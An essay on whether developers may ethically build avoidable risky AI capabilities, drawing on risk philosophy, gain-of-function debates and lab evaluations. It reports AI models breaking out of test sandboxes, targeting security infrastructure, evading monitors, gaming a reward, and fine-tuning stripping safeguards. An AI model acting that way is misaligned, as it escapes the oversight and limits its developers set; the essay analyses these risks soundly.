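# Whether It Is Ethical to Build Risky AI Capabilities That Could Be Avoided

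## What the question asks

A risky capability is something an AI system can do that creates a serious chance of grave harm, whether people misuse it or the system acts on its own. AI systems already have some capabilities of this kind. A system that finds flaws in software and writes working attacks on them could help a criminal shut down a hospital network. One that helps with laboratory biology could help someone start a pandemic, and one that works for days without supervision could do serious damage even if nobody misused it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, decide how far to pursue such capabilities, and in principle they could leave some out or delay them. Most of the people who would be harmed have no connection with these companies and have not been consulted.

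Whether a developer may build such a capability on purpose is a question in the ethics of risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), moral philosophers had not treated risk systematically until recently, partly because they could leave uncertainty to decision theory and judge only actions whose results were known.

### Capability, system and release

"Risky AI" can refer to a capability, a system that has it, or the release of that system, and a moral judgment about one does not necessarily apply to the others. The capability is what the system can do, such as exploiting a software flaw to break into a computer. The system is a trained model, in practice a very large file of numbers, plus the software around it. The release is a decision to give certain people access to the system on certain terms.

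Two releases of the same model, with the same capabilities, can carry quite different risks. In November 2026, the developer Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, according to a company statement carried by NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but automatic filters block requests for attack code and most biology research, and an older model answers those requests instead. Organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting can apply for Mythos, which has looser filters.

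A system's capabilities also differ from its inclinations. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), most of which a model could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, although the newer model is the better hacker, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The newer model seems to have a more dangerous capability but behave better. This result calls for some caution because Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

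An AI model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it, because thieves can steal it and the model itself can act during training or testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypted copies of the model, restricted access and constant monitoring for use inside the company. OpenAI's own rules require all of these before any customer is involved. OpenAI took these precautions because its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026. Whether it is ethical to build a model is therefore a separate question from whether it is ethical to sell it, though the two overlap a good deal.

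### Risk, hazard, misuse and misalignment

"Risk" has at least five established meanings in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's count, and two of them do most of the work in this debate. In one, risk is the probability of an unwanted event: a smoker's risk of dying early from smoking is about 50%. In the other, which has become the standard technical sense in many disciplines, risk is expected harm, the probability multiplied by some measure of severity:

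expected harm = probability × severity

A one-in-ten chance of killing ten people and a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people have the same expected harm, one death, but their probabilities differ by a factor of 100,000. Whether a danger sounds trivial can therefore depend on whether the speaker uses "risk" to mean probability or expected harm. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) calculates that if a new AI model had a one-in-a-million probability of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected toll would be 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 8,000 deaths, a lot for a single product. He takes that figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

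Another difficulty is that nobody has a reliable probability to put into the formula. Decision theorists speak of decisions "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are not, and building a new kind of AI system is a decision under uncertainty.

A hazard is a source of possible harm, however likely or unlikely that harm is. A can of petrol kept in a garden shed for the mower is a hazard. Moving the can away from the heater lowers the risk, but only replacing the mower with an electric one removes the hazard. Safety engineers generally prefer removal, which they call inherent safety, because a hazard that remains could always be triggered in a way nobody thought of. In AI, removing the hazard means leaving the capability out, whereas filters, vetting and monitoring only lower the risk.

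Misuse occurs when people use an AI system to do harm, much as a driver might use a car to run somebody down. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. Similarly, a call-centre worker whose bonus depends on the number of calls completed might start hanging up on customers. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a real AI system that behaved this way. Its designers wanted it to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for points, so it learned to steer in circles, collecting points without ever finishing the race.

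The same capability can lead to both kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists two ways a model that is good at hacking could cause severe damage: malicious people could direct it, or it could take unauthorised action on its own. To test for the second, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security infrastructure open as a temptation. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted that infrastructure in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, which is encouraging, though OpenAI later added a note to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

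### What "deliberately" covers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins its account of the ethics of risk with someone who throws a brick down on a person from a height. The thrower intends the harm, so the plan fails if the brick misses. Small changes to the story illustrate other possible meanings of "deliberately". Suppose a builder clearing a roof knows that people use the pavement below, but tosses the bricks over the edge because carrying them down would take all afternoon. He foresees a chance of harm but doesn't intend any, and would be glad if every brick missed. Another builder negligently overlooks the danger because he never looks over the edge, though any sensible person would have.

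Many philosophers hold that intended harm is harder to justify than harm that is merely foreseen, a view known as the doctrine of double effect. As usually stated, the doctrine does not excuse the builder who knows about the pavement, because someone who foresees a harm still needs a reason strong enough to outweigh it, and saving an afternoon is not strong enough. Criminal lawyers would call his conduct reckless, meaning that he knowingly ran an unjustified risk, and they generally treat recklessness as worse than negligence.

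AI adds a complication because a developer can aim at a capability without aiming at the harm it makes possible. The clearest example is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents it as a model trained to find exploitable flaws and confirm that they work. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI also trains its cyber models to refuse less often when a task could serve both attackers and defenders. OpenAI wanted this skill for customers who defend networks. It foresaw that the skill could also be used to hack hospitals, but we need not assume it wanted that. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* shows that an earlier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, had the same purpose. In a general-purpose model, the capability may be partly a by-product, since a system that gets better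 at programming tends to get better at breaking programs. But that is not much of an excuse once the developer has measured the skill and carries on.

Some cases don't fit this pattern. A criminal group that trains an attack tool intends the harm, and some dangers go unnoticed. Häggström points out that people have kept discovering new capabilities in leading models for months after release, and Bales and colleagues discuss systems that might appear safe during development and become dangerous afterwards. Whether a developer's failure to notice a danger counts as negligence depends on how hard the developer looked for it.

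### The danger in the developers' own words

Most of the documentary evidence suggests that the leading companies foresaw the risks. Häggström points to an early example in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources unaided, and called for more research into these risks. OpenAI released the model anyway. That was a mild warning about a weak system, and the warnings of 2026 are much more definite.

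OpenAI classifies its models under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then still in development. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and continued the rest.

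By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI then tested it on 20 newer flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by human experts, it built an attack on a hardened browser that could run commands on the underlying computer when someone opened a web page.

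Two days later OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable system the company had ever broadly deployed and its first at the Critical level. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that access went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak access programme, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to follow within days. OpenAI limited the advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a few vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had by then used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to build working attacks on 948 flaws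 in the core of the Linux operating system. Mozilla has begun to ship repairs for Firefox, which is the benefit OpenAI intended.

Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 classifications concern chemical and biological weapons. The third-party notes *CB Threat Models* describe a CB-1 model as one that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. MCNAIR's outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains it as the point at which a model could replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would otherwise need. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, on the ground that persistent weaknesses limit how far it can stand in for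 scarce experts. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with extra biological safeguards.

The line between those levels is less clear-cut than the labels suggest. In June, in the system card *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic described the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In November, Mythos 5.2 again stayed below CB-2. In one exercise, graders estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, though no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi accepts the verdict but reasonably asks what number would have produced the opposite one. Later that month, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*,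 the company postponed training its next generation of models until January 2027, a step its chief executive called precautionary.

Both companies name the danger and argue that their safeguards reduce it to an acceptable level. OpenAI believes that Astra's protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. The companies' own evidence for this is mixed. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden hacking help, it refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for its predecessor, and further filters back up the model's own refusals. But OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, and Astra sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when instructed to. The companies have therefore foreseen a grave hazard and some risk that remains despite the safeguards, though the size of that remaining risk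 is disputed.

### The argument against building

Häggström compares the developers' choice to that of a taxi driver at a rising drawbridge who proposes to jump the gap, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the developers, the driver asks the people he would put at risk. Häggström grants that the comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, because an advanced model may do far more good than saving five minutes, but he thinks the far larger number of lives at stake more than makes up for that. The strongest argument against building, stated in full, is as follows.

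1. Building the capability imposes a risk of grave harm on other people.
2. The risk is avoidable: the developer could leave it out and still obtain the benefit offered as its justification, by a safer means or at a bearable cost.
3. The people exposed to the risk have not consented to it.
4. No sufficient justification exists for exposing them anyway.
5. Therefore, building the capability is wrong.

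The conclusion depends on the moral principle that imposing a grave and avoidable risk on people without their consent or a sufficient justification wrongs them. Anyone who defends building these capabilities has to reject that principle or at least one of the premises. Häggström thinks developers should have to show before deployment that the risk is small, but a defender of building may well dispute that too.

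Premise 2 comes first, in the section on when a risky capability counts as avoidable. The section on whether people have a right not to be put at risk covers the linking principle and the part of premise 1 that treats a mere chance of harm as something one person imposes on another. The section on consent covers premise 3. The section on precaution covers two other parts of premise 1, how grave a risk must be and how much proof of it anyone needs.

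Premise 4 needs the most argument because it is true only if every excuse fails. Four sections each cover one excuse: that the world is already dangerous, that malevolent people are as great a threat as AI, that the expected benefits are large enough, and that someone else would build the capability if this developer did not. The final section assesses how much of the conclusion still holds.

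## When a risky capability counts as avoidable

Premise 2 of the argument against building is that a developer could leave out a risky capability and still get the benefit used to justify it, either by safer means or with tolerable drawbacks. People often use "avoidable" differently when they talk about AI risk. They may mean that one company could protect the public from the danger by not building the capability, or that the public would be safe if no company built it.

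### Three senses of "avoidable"

A risk is technically avoidable if people can get the benefit without building the capability. It is avoidable by one developer if that developer can end the danger alone. It is avoidable only collectively if the danger ends only when everyone able to build the capability refrains from building it.

Suppose three tanneries stand on a river, and a harmless salt would tan leather just as well as a poisonous one. Poisoning the river is then technically avoidable. If only one tannery uses the poisonous salt, it can make the water safe by switching. But if all three use it, and each discharges enough to make the water undrinkable on its own, one tannery switching doesn't help the people downstream.

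An argument can shift unnoticed from one of these claims to another. A critic might say that the danger is avoidable because software companies could find their flaws without an AI that writes attacks, and conclude that Anthropic could have kept the public safe by not building one. That conclusion doesn't follow if a rival is building the same thing. Defenders of building make the reverse mistake when they say that the risk is unavoidable because no single company can keep attack tools out of the world, and conclude that a company does nothing wrong by adding to it. That doesn't follow either, because a company can stop adding to a risk that it can't eliminate alone.

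In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of technology and security companies because the model was so good at hacking. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI was meanwhile finishing a similar model, also for a small set of companies. Sceptics cited by the research group Epoch AI have since pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. Anthropic could decide who used its own model but not whether others like it would exist.

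Premise 2 requires only that the risk is technically avoidable and that the developer is free not to add its own share, even if one company cannot make everyone safe. The developer may have an excuse if somebody else would create the same danger anyway, but that is an objection to premise 4. Premise 2 therefore depends mostly on whether there is a safer way to get the benefit.

### The necessity test

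Medical ethics already has a test for whether a risky experiment is avoidable. In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners, and in their judgment they listed ten conditions for experiments on human beings, known as the Nuremberg Code. The second condition is that an experiment should produce results for the good of society that are "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". Another limits the risk to what the humanitarian importance of the problem warrants. An experiment has to meet both conditions, so a trial of a headache pill that killed one volunteer in ten would be wrong even if no other method could show that the pill worked.

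In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani apply the Nuremberg Code to experiments that make flu viruses more contagious. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu until it spread between ferrets, which are a good though imperfect model for how flu spreads between people. The teams hoped to learn which mutations to look for in wild viruses and to help vaccine makers prepare. The Code was written to protect people who take part in experiments, but Lipsitch and Galvani think its principles apply even more strongly to research that endangers the public at large.

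Their estimate of the danger starts from American laboratories at the relevant level of security, where workers catch what they are studying about twice in every 1,000 laboratory-years. Ten laboratories working for ten years make 100 laboratory-years. If each of those years carries an independent 0.002 chance of an infection, then

P(at least one infection) = 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18%, which Lipsitch and Galvani round to "nearly 20%". Simple models of contagion put the chance that one infected worker starts an outbreak at anywhere from 5% to 60%. Multiplying gives

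0.18 × 0.05 ≈ 0.01 and 0.18 × 0.60 ≈ 0.11

so a moderate research programme would have a chance of roughly 1% to 11% of starting an outbreak of a flu to which hardly anyone is immune. An outbreak might still die out before it became a pandemic. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out deliberate release, and it leaves out less careful laboratories that repeat the work from the published results.

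Fouchier and Kawaoka disputed both the risk and the alternatives, and Lipsitch and Galvani quote and answer their objections in *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments*. Fouchier said that the infection rate was based on accidents with bacteria that had not spread further, and that the foreign laboratories where infections did spread had not met proper standards. He added that research had never triggered a virus pandemic. Lipsitch and Galvani reply that an engineered flu would probably spread more easily than those bacteria, and that the foreign laboratories held official safety certificates when they leaked. They also point to the H1N1 flu of 1977, which most likely came from a laboratory accident, and note that Kawaoka co-wrote an article describing the evidence.

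A contagious virus is more likely than the bacteria to start an outbreak once somebody has caught it, but the chance of catching it also depends on equipment and training, which may well be better than average in the leading laboratories. Lipsitch and Galvani accept that the probability in those laboratories is likely to be very low. But they gave an estimate, and they knew of no defender of the experiments who had given a different one.

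Kawaoka argued that ferret experiments help show which wild H5N1 viruses are dangerous, and that they proved the need to keep stockpiling H5N1 vaccine. But a mutation's effect depends on the virus's other genes. When researchers at MIT put the mutations from the two laboratories into a closely related H5N1 strain, the virus did not behave as predicted. The United States had also already stockpiled tens of millions of vaccine doses. Lipsitch and Galvani prefer computer modelling, experiments on separate parts of a virus, and the study of seasonal flu strains to which people already have some immunity. They would also fund vaccines that work against every kind of flu.

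Fouchier and Kawaoka answered that these safer methods do not address the same scientific question, and Lipsitch and Galvani agree that they may not. They disagree about what counts as the benefit. The US health department's rule allowed funding if no safer method could address "the same scientific question". But almost nothing but a ferret experiment can show which mutations make H5N1 spread between ferrets, so researchers who describe their question narrowly enough will always meet this condition. Lipsitch and Galvani ask instead whether a safer method could bring the same benefit to public health.

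AI developers can make a dangerous capability necessary by definition by describing its benefit narrowly, for example as "a model that can break into a hardened browser". If the benefit is instead described as fewer break-ins to hospital computers, other means become relevant, including human auditors, weaker models and rewriting old programs in safer languages.

Describing the benefit very broadly is unfair in the opposite direction. There is always some safer way to "improve human health", such as handing out mosquito nets, so a test worded like that would forbid nearly all risky research. It is reasonable to describe the benefit as something that happens to people, and then ask whether an alternative would achieve the same thing in a comparable time.

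### Removing a hazard or containing it

A safer method may remove a hazard or merely contain it. A pesticide factory that stores a poisonous gas can contain the hazard with alarms, stronger tanks and a device that neutralises any gas that escapes. But several of these safeguards can fail at once if, for example, a power cut disables both the alarm and the neutralising device, or a manager turns them off to save money. The factory could instead remove the hazard by switching to a process that never produces the gas, an approach called inherent safety. The new process may need a solvent that catches fire more easily, though, so engineers have to compare whole processes.

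Most safety measures in AI, including training a model to refuse requests, contain risky capabilities the model already has. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) explains that containment works badly for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. A little further training on suitable text can consistently undo the existing protections within several hundred steps (often far fewer), and the developer cannot recall the copies.

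Inherent safety in AI can be partial. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) mention that a system can be designed to be less dangerous by limiting its knowledge to one field, restricting its actions, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. Even a well-designed system will probably need outside controls. *AI Safety* (2026) treats safe model design and independent checks on the whole system as complementary.

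### Leaving out agency

An AI agent acts on its surroundings to achieve goals. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (the actions open to a system), each of which is a matter of degree. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but unable to move, may be very intelligent and yet have no affordances. Their proposal, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is to build a highly intelligent system, called Scientist AI, with as little goal-directedness and as few affordances as possible.

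Today's leading models learn first by continuing text that people wrote and then by receiving rewards for answers that people like. Bengio and his co-authors suspect that the first stage teaches a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, and that the second teaches it to steer people. A Scientist AI would learn only to explain its data and to estimate how likely statements are to be true. One part would propose theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions. Such a system could suggest hypotheses and design experiments for medical researchers. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI. If an agent proposed to install a software patch, the Scientist AI would estimate the risk of harm, and the patch would go ahead only if that risk was low enough.

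The design has become more definite since 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two main features. First, the training data strictly separates "someone claimed that this drug works" from "this drug works", so the system has to explain why people say things and gets no reward for talking like them. Second, training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. Separate code, which people can inspect, would carry out any actions.

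They also prove a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The predictors that training might start from can be sorted into groups that fit the data equally well. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. With invented figures of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a predictor could cause a planned disaster only by consistently understating the harm across many separate questions. They expect C to be modest because nothing in the training rewards that pattern.

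Those expectations are plausible, but nobody has measured either quantity in a working system. Bengio and colleagues state what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they do not supply a finished method. They also exclude deliberate misuse, honest errors and the safety of any agent built around the predictor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from Bengio's organisation LawZero, calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

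A developer in 2026 could not simply have built a Scientist AI in place of its next agent. The idea of technical avoidability is incomplete without a date, because a risk that nobody can avoid this year may be avoidable in five years. Avoiding that risk would mean waiting, which could be bearable for an office assistant but much harder to bear for a medical tool. But a company that spends billions on agents and almost nothing on the alternative has a weak excuse if it says that no alternative exists.

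More modestly, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers may build agents but should stop short of full autonomy. It distinguishes five levels of autonomy. At the first, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has laid out. At the third, it picks which tools to use and how, and at the fourth, it decides for itself when to continue. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, and people no longer set the limits of what it can do.

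Mitchell and colleagues consider risks to values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and find that many of them grow as people hand over control to AI. They give the example of a night in 1980 when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and recognised a false alarm. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even highly general AI, which some hope will solve problems like climate change and hunger, should stay under some human control.

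"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that full autonomy has "no clear benefit", which seems to conflict with its own analysis that usefulness and efficiency can also rise with autonomy, since a more autonomous system needs less guidance and can finish more kinds of task. To support its conclusion, the paper needs to show that a semi-autonomous system would provide most of the same benefit. That is plausible for booking travel, where a person can approve the purchase in seconds. It is less plausible for software work, where agents that write and run their own code are now common products and much of their value comes from nobody having to watch each step. Many of these agents run in a sandbox, however, and a developer who keeps them there gives up some autonomy but loses fairly little of the benefit.

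### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

The best experimental evidence that developers can leave a capability out of a model concerns biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a language model would lack knowledge of a subject if its training text never covered it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments.

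The filter worked in two stages. A simple program first searched for words connected with dangerous biology and kept every document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the text. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, then classified the rest as documents to keep or remove. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search had caught, about 8% of the documents in the main part of training. The two-stage filter took less than 1% as much computing as training a model.

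The researchers then tested the models on biology that is harmless in itself but related to bioweapons. On questions without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities did not visibly suffer. To simulate an attack, the researchers trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing biology, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with the best existing protections. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, not specifically about biology, was enough to break a leading rival method called circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

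Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing facts. The filtered models did well when given a passage that contained the answer, so a model with a search engine could look up much of what its developer had removed. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences worked when attackers both retrained a model and gave it the passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same search engine without the model's help, which limits how much the model adds. That seems right for a small model that mostly repeats facts, but it is less reassuring for a 2026 model that can work out a plan from a few published papers.

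Another limitation is that the researchers didn't test how much knowledge a vaccine researcher would lose. They checked that their models still knew ordinary school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap too much with the dangerous material. They suggest that a company running a model on its own computers could leave the dangerous material out of the model and give trusted users access to a separate database of the missing knowledge. Most users would then have a model without the hazard, while the small group with database access would have one that still needed safeguards.

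Dangerous biological knowledge looks largely avoidable in a general assistant, and avoiding it seems to take few resources. But O'Brien and colleagues used models much smaller than frontier ones and tested knowledge of facts rather than the ability to make a weapon, so this conclusion calls for some caution with the largest models.

### When the danger comes with the benefit

Biology may be a favourable case because much of the dangerous knowledge is in documents that a filter can recognise. By contrast, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help, and that the same abilities serve both defence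 and attack.

Removing any obvious set of documents from the training data would not prevent this. If a developer removed everything about how programs go wrong, the model would program poorly. The skill also depends on how the model is used. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack and found that its performance was still improving at that limit. A developer who tests a model briefly may therefore believe it has left out a capability that a user with a larger budget will find.

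Entanglement is a serious objection to premise 2, but it explains only why a good programming model will have some skill at attack, not why a company should train a model specifically for attack, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. A developer can also limit which other capabilities accompany that skill. A coding assistant that has no internet access and stops after an hour may know as much about software flaws as Mythos does, but it has far fewer ways to use that knowledge against a hospital.

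Agency is difficult to avoid mostly for commercial reasons. Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, and reporting what happened. Ordinary software could repeat those steps thousands of times a day. Companies have reason to write that software because customers pay for finished work and a rival may already be offering it. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to favour more autonomous systems, and Fortune (2026) describes Bengio's approach as sharply opposed to the direction of most frontier laboratories. Even LawZero now lists agentic extensions of its predictor, with the guardrail built in, among its current research directions.

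Because of these pressures, a safe tool may stay safe only if its users and the company's competitors all refrain from adding agency, in which case the company cannot avoid the risk alone. But the pressures do not make agency technically necessary. To conclude from "the market will turn tools into agents" that "we had to build an agent" is to make the mistake that the tannery example illustrates. The company could have sold the tool, though it might have lost money. How large a loss is bearable is a fair question, but it is separate from whether people could have had the benefit safely.

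### Building a danger in order to study it

The hardest cases arise when someone builds a dangerous model to make others safer. A researcher may want to know how a deceptive agent behaves, or whether a safeguard holds against a capable attacker. The dangerous capability is what the researcher is studying, so it seems beside the point to object that it could have been left out.

That reply does not satisfy the necessity test as it stands, for the same reason as in the ferret case. An experiment on a dangerous thing is always necessary for learning about that very thing, so the researcher has to say what people would gain from the knowledge and why nothing safer would provide it.

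Researchers can often learn much of what they need from a safer substitute. O'Brien and colleagues learned a good deal about protecting models from attackers by using small models and harmless facts, much as a virologist can study separate proteins without assembling a complete virus. But substitutes can't answer every question. Lipsitch and Galvani concede that fully understanding how flu spreads between people will eventually require studies of intact viruses, and small models may not show how a much larger one would behave. Even when no substitute would answer the question, the risky capability still counts as avoidable unless the answer would help to protect someone.

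A team might propose to build an AI that can shut down a hospital network, to prove that hospitals need better security. Kawaoka made a similar case for another of his experiments, which produced a virus resembling the 1918 flu. He said it strongly supported stockpiling antiviral drugs. Lipsitch and Galvani objected that the stockpile was already justified. Hospitals likewise already have ample reason to improve their security. The team might answer that officials ignore warnings until they see a demonstration. This is sometimes true, but a demonstration with an existing model on a mock network would usually be just as persuasive.

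Testing a model that already exists is much easier to defend, because the test can uncover a danger without anyone having to create it first. For example, Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could make a model believe they were about to replace it, to see whether it reveals hidden aims, provided they do this extremely carefully and in a sandbox. Testing can still cause harm, as the July break-in showed.

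The analogy with flu research is weakest for software defence, and the difference favours the developers. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could repair their own code before similar models became widely available. A flaw that an AI finds in Firefox is in the browser people use, so repairing it protects them directly, whereas a mutation that matters in a laboratory virus may not matter in a wild one. If weaker models and human auditors would have missed the flaw, the necessity test may well permit using a dangerous model to find it. The test gives less support to having built the model in the first place, unless the developer had good reason at the time to expect that defenders would need it.

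The test also applies to each part of a capability separately. For example, defenders need to find flaws more often than they need to turn them into working attacks, which is a separate skill. A working attack proves that a flaw is real and serious, which helps maintainers who have more reports than they can handle. For many flaws, though, a clear description and a harmless crash would be enough proof. To justify the attacks on Linux that its researchers built with GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI would have to show that the maintainers could not have fixed the flaws without those attacks.

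## Whether people have a right not to be put at risk

A developer who could have left out a dangerous capability did not necessarily owe it to anyone to do so. The argument against building it also depends on the principle that imposing an avoidable risk wrongs the people exposed to it, including those who are never harmed, which with most risks is nearly everyone.

### Exposure that never turns into harm

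In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) imagines that Smith and Jones find a pistol on a table and don't know whether it is loaded. On a whim, Smith aims it at Jones and pulls the trigger. The magazine is empty, so nothing happens. In hindsight Jones was never in danger, but Smith still should not have done it, even if Jones was looking the other way and never finds out.

If only results counted, Smith would have done nothing wrong. Neither would an engineer described in Hansson (2004), *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, who decides not to reinforce a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under one very heavy load. The bridge happens to hold. Hansson objects that judging acts only by their results could not guide the engineer, because she has to decide before she knows how things will turn out. For the same reason, a developer can't defend the release of a dangerous AI model by pointing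 out a year later that nothing went wrong.

Fear can't fully explain why Smith wrongs Jones by putting him at risk. Jones may not notice the risk, and people sometimes fear things that pose no danger.

Philosophers disagree about whether a risk is itself a harm. Claire Finkelstein holds that it can be. If an airline lets a plane take off with defects that could stop an engine in bad conditions, she thinks the passengers are worse off from take-off, even if they land safely. Stephen Perry originally held that a risk can't be a harm, because talk of risk mostly reflects what people don't know. Suppose a toxin in a factory's air makes 25% of the workers seriously ill. Each worker either has the bodily traits that let the toxin act or lacks them, and a worker who lacks them loses nothing by breathing the air. Perry later qualified this view, because some toxins leave everyone who breathes them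 more prone to disease.

John Oberdiek agrees with Perry that risks are not harms, but he thinks that putting people at risk reduces their autonomy by taking away safe options. If someone hides a trap on a path, walkers lose the option of stepping there safely, whether or not they ever learn of the trap. A drunk driver takes safe options away from everyone nearby in the same way. Kenneth Simons, who reviewed Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk* for the online journal Jotwell (2018), doubts that lost options are what victims mind. He imagines a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. It could cause fatal bleeding at any time, and nothing the patient chooses to do makes that more likely. The patient has an obvious complaint, but it is about dying rather than about having fewer safe choices. An engineered virus would threaten people in much the same way, whatever they chose to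 do.

Oberdiek's account also seems to cover too much. Steigleder points out that workers who dig up a pavement to repair a pipe restrict where people can walk, but wrong nobody if they fence off the holes. He instead derives the right against risk from the right not to be harmed. If Jones has a right that Smith not shoot him, Smith has a duty to leave Jones's life alone, and he gambles with that life if he pulls the trigger of a pistol that might be loaded. The relevant danger is the one a reasonable person would have to assume at the time. This reasoning works whether or not the risk is itself a harm, and it seems enough for premise 1 of the argument against building. An AI developer who exposes people to a serious chance of catastrophe has done something to them that needs justification.

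### The problem of paralysis

Nearly everything people do puts somebody at risk. If everyone had an absolute right not to be exposed to any risk, nobody could drive through a town or heat a house with coal, because coal smoke slightly raises the neighbours' chance of illness. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Robert Nozick raised it in 1974 by asking how likely a rights-violating harm must be before exposing someone to the risk of it also violates their rights.

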